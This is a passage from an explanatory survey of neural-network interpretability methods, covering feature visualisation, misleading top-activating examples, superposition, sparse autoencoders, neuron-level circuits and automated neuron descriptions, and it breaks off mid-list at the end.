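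### Evidence from unaltered networks

Even in an ordinary network, with no fooling circuit deliberately built in, synthetic images could activate different units from photographs and still produce the same output. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made a synthetic image for each class's output unit, ran it through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

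In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored about 0, meaning that a synthetic cat, for instance, was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. I think this goes somewhat too far. A synthetic image can lack the usual colours and background of a class and still show the right object, and the check covered only output units in one network. The 82% accuracy in the forced-choice test also means the pictures carry some information about photographs. But the middle layers contain units for textures and parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat ought to activate at least some of these units that a real cat does.

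### What an extreme can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that would apply even to perfect activation maximisation. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Suppose we know which image gives the lowest activation, which gives the highest, and the two values $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Predicting the halfway value for every other image can never be wrong by more than

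$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem is that no other rule for turning this information into predictions can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule has at least this much error. We can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

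Two units can have the same pictures but respond differently to another image. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes $f = (6x_1 + x_2)/7$ and another computes $f = (x_1 + 6x_2)/7$. Both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their pictures are identical. But at (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.86 and the second's is 0.14. If we had fixed the length of the image vector instead of limiting each pixel's range, the image that maximised the activation would have given us the weights, but only because we already knew that the unit was linear.

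This worst-case result shows that a unit with the same pictures could behave very differently, but not how often training produces such a unit. The human tests are better evidence about ordinary units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and combining them with other methods.

### The interpretability illusion

Real examples can mislead people in an ordinary network too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google had released three years earlier. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear theme, but it depended on the dataset:

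| Dataset | Theme of the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events, introduced by a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Anyone who had looked only at Quora would probably have called it a song neuron.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns everywhere. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

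The annotators did equally well with random directions, which are blends of the layer's neurons. Both found a pattern in 82% of those sets. So a clear theme in a neuron's top ten images is not evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than any other direction in the layer.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction will often come from one cluster, so they share a theme even if the direction has no meaning of its own. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each has a different cluster at its edge. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

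The experiment shows that a neuron's top examples can convincingly suggest a single concept when the neuron doesn't represent one, and that a second dataset can expose the mistake. The neurons it tested are coordinates of the layer's output, so it doesn't show that MLP neurons behave the same way.

### Looking beyond the top examples

Even with one dataset, the top few examples can misdescribe a unit. A histogram, which counts how many images fall into each range of activation, shows how. Here is an invented one for a unit tested on 10,000 photographs:

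| Activation | Dog faces | Flowers | Other | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 300 | 500 | 8,200 | 9,000 |
| 2–4 | 60 | 240 | 400 | 700 |
| 4–6 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 240 |
| 6–8 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 8–10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The nine images that activate the unit most all show dog faces. Yet of the 300 images with an activation above 4, only 75 show dog faces and 185 show flowers. The unit also responds weakly to most dog faces, with 300 of the 435 activating it by less than 2. Later layers receive all these activations, so "dog face detector" poorly describes what the unit contributes. Yosinski and colleagues found a real channel somewhat like this with their webcam tool.

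A synthetic image is more extreme and can be even less typical. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random static. Static varies around mid-grey, so the most probable image is plain grey, although real static practically never looks like that. If the unit's activation measures how probable an image is as static, activation maximisation will produce a plain grey image.

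A simple remedy is to divide the unit's range of activations into bands and look at random images from each, along with the number of images in the band. In the invented example, a few images from the 4–6 band would reveal the flowers. Neither of the human experiments tested this kind of display, since their reference images all came from the extremes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested this with words. They sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In any one dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. Chance would produce far fewer matches across all four, so some neurons do have a consistent relationship with certain words, but most of the relationships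 found in one dataset didn't hold in the others.

### Stating a prediction in advance

Even with more examples, a researcher can still choose whichever description fits. Leavitt and Morcos argue that claims about units need to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove them wrong. They blame pictures for part of the problem, because a striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not it is accurate. A similar problem had appeared earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights had been replaced with random ones.

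Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague claim. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because nobody has said what would count against it. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without doing anything useful. Their strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a curve-selective combination would do more damage than removing single neurons.

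A description based on pictures can be tested the same way. After looking at the top nine images in the invented example, a researcher could predict that at least 80% of dog faces will activate the unit above 4, and that most images that activate it above 4 will show dog faces. The actual figures are 17% and 25%, so both predictions fail. The researcher should write down the threshold and the percentages before looking at new images, ideally from another dataset, because someone who picks the threshold afterwards can usually find one that makes the description look better.

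Psychology adopted similar rules after many of its published findings failed to replicate. One was pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites it among the reforms that interpretability research could learn from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that studies which intervene on a network now come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but that their hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. One remaining obstacle is that researchers need a stable unit to intervene on before they can predict what an intervention will do.

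## Is a single unit the right thing to look at?

A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers for each input. Researchers can read each unit separately, or they can read a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. A unit is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. If other directions are just as easy to interpret, researchers may have been studying units only because they are convenient.

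### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions. The team included Erhan, Goodfellow and Fergus, who had all published work on what single units respond to. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, the top example for unit $i$ is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \; \phi(x) \cdot e_i$$

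Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images not used to train the network, and $e_i$ is the direction of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and again looked at the images with the highest values.

In a network for handwritten digits, the images that activated one unit most strongly shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions in the space of activations also shared strokes, such as a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for both units and random directions also seemed to share features. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

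They judged this by eye from a few rows of images, and the test is easy to pass. There are only ten digits, so a row of mostly 2s will share some strokes however the images were selected. Bolukbasi and colleagues later ran a blind test on BERT and got the same result. They argue that this happens because similar inputs cluster together. If they are right, top examples can't show whether units are special, because the examples would look coherent either way.

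### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to look for a difference that might not show up in top examples. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet and applied a random rotation $Q$, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256. The squared weights in each sum add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and no single unit dominates.

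The rotation doesn't affect the network's answers. Let $f$ be the network up to this layer and $g$ the rest. The later layers can undo the rotation before doing anything else:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The full rotation leaves accuracy unchanged by construction, but it reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. In the extended version of the study, Zhou and colleagues report that the best single unit matched most concepts better than the best direction after rotation did.

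Directions in this layer do not generally match labelled concepts, probably because the ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis. A network can be equally accurate without such matches.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the few images with the strongest activations had anything in common, and any theme counted. Network Dissection requires the active positions across a whole dataset to overlap with a concept from a fixed list. Suppose a direction blends a dog unit with a train unit. Its top nine images might all show dogs, while its most active positions are split between dogs and trains and match neither well.

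However, the rotation experiment only shows that units are better than random directions, which are a weak baseline. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. Explanations based on principal components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier to interpret than those based on units. So well-chosen directions can be better than units, even in an architecture where units are much better than random directions.

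### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these units polysemantic and gives an example from GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit's synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it seems to detect each of these separately rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

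A unit can also respond to varied images without being polysemantic. GoogLeNet has separate units for dogs' heads facing left and dogs' heads facing right, and a later unit combines them. The later unit's top examples look different, but they all show a dog's head.

Nguyen and colleagues had seen mixed units four years earlier, in the fully connected layers near the end of a classifier. Activation maximisation kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub for one of these units. Other units in the same layers gave more uniform images, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

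Polysemantic units make it much harder to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

In the middle layers of GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a clue to why training produces such units. One unit there detects cars from the pattern of windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a dedicated unit. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

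### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues later studied superposition in small artificial networks. As a simple illustration, a layer of two units could represent three features, with activations (1, 0) for feature A, (0, 1) for feature B and (0.71, 0.71) for feature C.

Unit 1 has an activation of 1 for A and 0.71 for C. If the dataset contains at least nine clear examples of A, the top nine images for unit 1 will all show A. The top images for unit 2 will likewise all show B. A researcher could look at the top examples of every unit in this layer without finding out that the layer represents C.

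The next layer can still recover all three features from the activations $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$A = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad B = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1), \quad C = \mathrm{relu}(2.41x_1 + 2.41x_2 - 2.41)$$

| Features in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A recovered | B recovered | C recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
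| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.41 |

This depends on the ReLU. A linear function can't recover three independent values from two numbers, but the ReLU can remove the interference between features when only one is present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same point about real networks.

As the last row of the table shows, when A and B appear together, the next layer detects neither and instead detects a strong C. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, then among 10,000 images, sharing the units makes C available in the roughly 100 that contain it and causes this error in only about one. If each feature appeared in half of all images, A and B would appear together in about 2,500 of the 10,000, and sharing would cause too many errors to be worthwhile.

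Cars and dogs fit this pattern if photographs rarely show both. Interference can also be much weaker in a larger layer. The cosine of the angle between A and C is 0.71, whereas for two random directions in a layer of 512 units its magnitude is typically about 0.04. A layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

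Superposition also complicates ablation. If we set unit 1 to zero, an image of C gives (0, 0.71), and the next layer responds as it would to a fairly strong B. Someone who believed unit 1 detected only A would not expect removing it to affect images of C.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer might have only as many features as units, but with each feature spread over several units. A rotation could then give every feature its own axis. With superposition, such as three features in two dimensions, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes.

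*Polytope Lens* also raises a problem with directions. In a nonlinear network, making an activation pattern stronger or weaker can switch later units on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. In the example, C at half strength gives (0.35, 0.35), and the next layer doesn't detect it.

### Replacing units with learned features

If a layer has more features than units, one solution is to train a second network to find the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's activations $x$ and turns them into a longer list of feature activations $f$, then reconstructs the original activations from that list:

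$$f = \mathrm{relu}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the original layer. In a common version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards low feature activation. Olshausen and Field used a similar objective for image patches. Here the data are a network's activations, and an encoder computes the features in one step.

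In the two-unit example, the three formulas for recovering A, B and C already have the form of an encoder, and the decoder's columns would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Training would find a separate feature for C because it lowers the penalty. Reconstructing an image of C takes a total activation of 1 with that feature, compared with 1.41 when the autoencoder has to combine 0.71 of A and 0.71 of B.

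Researchers can then study each feature with the same methods as a unit.

### Are learned features easier to recognise?

In an early comparison, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that learned features in a language model were substantially more interpretable than individual neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one person, a member of the research team, rated the 162 neurons and learned features, using examples from across each one's range of activations.

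Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test on image classifiers, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. They adapted the forced-choice test of Borowski and colleagues so that each participant judged images for neurons or for learned features, but not both.

The learned features came from non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method approximates a table of activations $A$, with one row per input, as a product of two tables that contain no negative numbers:

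$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \geq 0, \; D \geq 0$$

The columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $Z$ records how strongly each feature is present in each input. Colin and colleagues chose this method because activations after a ReLU are never negative, whereas an SAE can learn directions that no real activation could have. They also consider it more stable.

One study compared 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with learned features from the same networks. The learned features were easier to recognise in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. The researchers also identified a way the meaning of the images could bias earlier versions of the test and added a control for it, which strengthens the study.

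They also measured how widely each learned direction $d$ is spread over the $p$ neurons in its layer:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the weights and $\|d\|_2$ is the direction's length. The score is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all neurons. In the two-unit example, A and B score 1 and C scores 0.

The directions in ResNet50 were more spread out than those in VGG16. Colin and colleagues interpret this as more superposition, though features that are merely rotated away from the neurons would also lower the score. Either way, the spread affects comparisons between networks. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged learned features, but this difference did not appear when they judged neurons.

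Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a small pilot on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They chose 100 neurons and 100 features at random. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE that learns to imitate part of a network. For each neuron or feature, an image generator produced four images that activated it strongly, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed a shared concept.

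| | Average rating | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Learned features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large, but the rater was a language model and the images were synthetic. In a related test, four people rated images for learned features on the same scale, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so the absolute ratings depend heavily on the rater. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because the same model rated both under the same instructions.

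All these tests measure whether people or models can recognise a theme in a set of examples. A learned feature could score well on them without capturing how the network computes its answer.

### What learned features cost

An SAE's reconstruction is not exact. In the two-unit example, A and B together give activations of (1, 1), but the encoder gives C a value of 2.41, which the decoder turns into (1.71, 1.71). The difference between the activations and their reconstruction is the error term. If the network's answer depends on information in the error term, the features can't fully explain that answer.

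In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this error in language models using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also measured stability, roughly the share of units or features that remain distinguishable when several are active at once.

| | Variation captured | Stable share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
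| Ordinary SAE features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Features from their larger SAEs | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Neurons capture all the variation because they are the activations. The ordinary features missed about half of it. Hu and colleagues reduced the reconstruction error almost to zero with SAEs that used a threshold activation and were large enough for the amount of data. The error may therefore be a practical problem rather than a fundamental one, although a reconstruction that is close on average can still lose a detail that matters for a particular answer.

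Another problem is that an SAE's features depend on its settings. A feature in one SAE can split into several narrower ones in another, or several can merge into a broader one. There may be no obvious reason to prefer a single "dog" feature to separate features for terriers and hounds.

The penalty can also cause absorption, which makes features less accurate. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by two directions at right angles, both with strength 1 in a photograph of a dog. An SAE with a feature for each has a penalty of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 1.41. The SAE may therefore learn a "dog" feature that includes "animal", while its "animal" feature stays off for dogs. Someone looking at the top examples of the "animal" feature would probably not notice that dogs are missing.

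Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a second model to check, because when a feature is hard to interpret, the cause might be the network or the SAE. SAEs also take time and computing power to train, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants to follow a network's features as it learns.

### The case for neurons

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if neurons were clearly a worse alternative. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. They tested how few neurons or SAE features are enough to account for how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

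They use the term circuit for a small part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To test a circuit $C$, they fix every neuron outside it at its average over a dataset. They then measure $m(C)$, the average difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The test also uses $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(\emptyset)$ with all the neurons fixed, and $m(\bar{C})$ with only the circuit's neurons fixed:

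$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally, and is ideally 1. Completeness measures how much remains without the circuit, so despite its name it is ideally 0. Suppose the score difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with all the neurons fixed, 4.8 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with only the circuit fixed. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

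Both measures are necessary, because a circuit with high faithfulness may have a duplicate elsewhere in the network.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. One was to read the activations of MLP neurons before the down-projection, the step that combines 14,336 activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had treated those 4,096 numbers as "neurons", but individually they are no more likely to be meaningful than the stream's own coordinates. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

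The other change concerns how to choose the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them, so testing each one would take too long. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate each neuron's effect and keep those with the highest estimates. A common method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two values of the neuron's activation. It is fairly slow and can be noisy in deep networks.

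Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which calculates the gradient once and treats parts of the network as linear. For example, Llama's neurons use the nonlinearity $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x = 1$, its value is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope would overstate the input's contribution by 27%. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which gives the correct value of 0.73. Where the network multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each number half of the credit so that the product isn't counted twice. These approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

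With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits had still needed to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The SAEs had eight times as many features as the layers they described, and their circuits could include error terms. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

This is good evidence that researchers can explain a language model's behaviour on a task with a small set of neurons, at least when they read the neurons in the right place. But verb agreement is a simple task. The attention blocks also kept working normally while the other neurons were fixed, so the 200 neurons aren't the model's whole mechanism for verb agreement.

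### Few neurons, but not necessarily readable ones

A behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if none of them has a single meaning. In the two-unit example, the next layer needs both units to recover A, B or C, so each of the three circuits contains only two units, but both are polysemantic. Similarly, a neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in other sentences, which a test on verb agreement wouldn't reveal.

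Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For example, in their case study they asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They then picked 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions, written by a language model, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

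Multiplying the activations of a group's neurons by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups tested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. So the groups have fairly specific effects, although they cover only 9% of the neurons in the circuit.

Individual neurons did not always match their group's label. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one whose description is words ending in "un". But changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough, for most of 50 similar questions, to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

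## Does inspecting units still work in deeper and larger networks?

GoogLeNet, the source of many of the best-known pictures of units, has about seven thousand units. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Inspection could fail at this scale for several separate reasons. Activation maximisation might stop producing legible pictures, people might not have time to look at every unit, or the units themselves might be harder to interpret. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. Sharper pictures, for example, don't reduce the number of different things a polysemantic unit responds to.

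### Why pictures get worse with depth

The usual method for making synthetic images, from *Feature Visualization*, rescales the image's frequencies to favour broad patterns, and randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image between steps. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and stronger random changes. About a dozen kinds of change were enough for VGG, but no number of them produces legible images for newer architectures.

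Fel and colleagues made images for the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each frequency. The images contained far more fine, high-frequency detail than ImageNet photographs do. Images made for VGG and the early digit classifier LeNet did not have this excess. The usual method of making these images slows the growth of high frequencies but sets no limit on them, and the researchers suggest that high frequencies eventually dominate in very deep networks.

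Their method, MACO, sets a limit. Each wave that makes up an image has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

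Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into an image, $\tau$ is a random change to that image, and $a$ is the unit's activation. Cropping and added noise are the only random changes needed, and there is no penalty term to tune.

Phases alone can produce a recognisable shape because edges and shapes depend mostly on how the waves line up. For example, if sixteen waves of different frequencies, each of strength 1, all have a crest at the same point, they add up to 16 there and largely cancel elsewhere, which gives a sharp spot. With random phases, the same waves look like static. Experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects by phase much more than by magnitude.

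The constraint prevents MACO from producing some images that would strongly activate a unit. For example, a unit that prefers uniform fine stripes would respond best to an image with nearly all its strength at one frequency. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs, for instance when a network relies on a spurious pattern. More natural images also activate the units less. Without the cropping and noise, MACO's images for one transformer activated their output units more than twice as strongly but looked less like photographs.

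Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures help people understand a unit by repeating the experiment in which people see two partly covered copies of a photograph and choose the one that activates the unit more. They recruited 174 participants and used output units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw images made the older way. The older images were not significantly better than no images. Even so, the transformer's units were harder to understand than those of the other two networks.

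Other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often. For images made to activate a ResNet's output units, six other networks identified the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. Patterns that exploit one network's quirks should transfer poorly, so this suggests that MACO's images rely less on such quirks. But all these tests used output units, whose classes we already know. Fel and colleagues also show pictures of channels inside a transformer, but don't test whether they help anyone.

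### Which parts of a transformer can be pictured?

Activation maximisation works on only some of the lists of numbers in a transformer. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) first tried it on the queries, keys and values in the attention blocks of a model called ViT-B/16. An attention block compares one token's query with another token's key to determine how much of the second token's value the first receives. Single entries of these lists produced fine-grained, meaningless patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers, while MLP neurons produced legible pictures.

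Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to the MLP having more room to keep concepts apart. ViT-B/16 represents each square of the image with 3,072 numbers in the middle of an MLP, but with only 768 in most other places. Another possible explanation is the rotation argument. The model uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and rotating both in the same way doesn't change those products, so a single entry has no special meaning. MLP neurons are more numerous and also come after a nonlinearity, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

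To visualise neurons in 38 vision transformers, they adjusted an image to maximise the sum of a neuron's activations over all the image's squares, while applying jitter, random colour shifts and random noise. As in convolutional networks, early layers responded to edges and textures and later ones to objects. In CLIP, some neurons responded to more abstract themes, such as death.

Next to each picture, Ghiasi and colleagues print the photographs that most activate the neuron, with a map of where it is active. For one picture that looked like gravel, the top photograph showed a lizard on a gravel road. The map covered the gravel but not the lizard, which supports the simpler reading that the neuron responds to gravel. Such maps stop being informative in the last block, where every token takes on information about the whole image. The model normally classifies from its class token, with 84.2%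 accuracy. When they applied the same final layer to the token for a single image square instead, accuracy was 75.8% on average.

The noise added in this method is controversial. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that it is so strong that the procedure is effectively a random search. When they removed or weakened the noise, the pictures became unintelligible, and they decided not to use synthetic images for transformers. The noise might legitimately favour patterns that survive it, as jitter does, but then the legibility of the pictures depends heavily on the researcher's choice of noise.

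In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied the same procedure to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that real example images are much easier to interpret when people also see the most active square of each image and the image's class. In this 2025 study, people who rated examples without knowing their source found SAE features more interpretable than neurons across all layers.

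### Descriptions written by a language model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $1.6 million. It is cheaper to have language models describe the units and check the descriptions.

Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that was already four years old:

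1. An explainer model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. A simulator model reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

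A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose the description is "names of months", but the neuron also responds to the verb "may":

| Token | In | March | she | may | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.875, even though the description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. If the neuron responded to "may" as strongly as to "March", the score would fall to 0.61.

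Most of the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. A description can score poorly because the neuron has no simple meaning, because the explainer failed to identify the meaning, or because the simulator applied the description to the text incorrectly.

The cost has fallen quickly since then. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) to write descriptions, and covered every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that another system, EleutherAI's Delphi, cuts the cost by a factor of about 150. Delphi uses open models, and to score a description, a model only has to detect which texts activate the unit, instead of predicting a number for every token.

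Even token-by-token scoring is now practical. One run in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) covered 400 neurons with 4,399 requests to a model, or about 11 per neuron. At that rate, scoring one description for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 5 million requests, which is around three days at the service's limit of 1,200 requests a minute.

That study is mainly about structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which can lead to a good score even when the description is useless. For instance, if someone cut all the test texts so that the strongest activation fell near the end, a simulator could score well by always predicting high values there.

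Even when explanations are cheap to produce, top-activating examples can mislead an explainer model just as they mislead people. Scoring an explanation on texts that activate the unit weakly or moderately is therefore more informative than scoring it on more top examples.

For image networks, a computer can also assess units without describing them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's top examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses these lists to compute how clear the examples' common theme is, how many distinct themes they have, and which units duplicate each other. The researchers compared these measures with people's judgements in user studies.

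### Measuring a neuron against a stated set of inputs

Both people and explainer models usually start from a neuron and look for a concept. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) starts from a concept and measures every neuron's response to it at once. Wilam argues that a neuron's response to a concept is a distribution, because two texts with the same concept differ in many other ways. A result therefore means little unless the researcher states which texts it covers, its unit of measurement, and how much it would change with new texts.

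Wilam's concepts are elements of the Python programming language, such as the `for` loop. A program generates three sets of prompts:

- In set A, `for` begins a loop.
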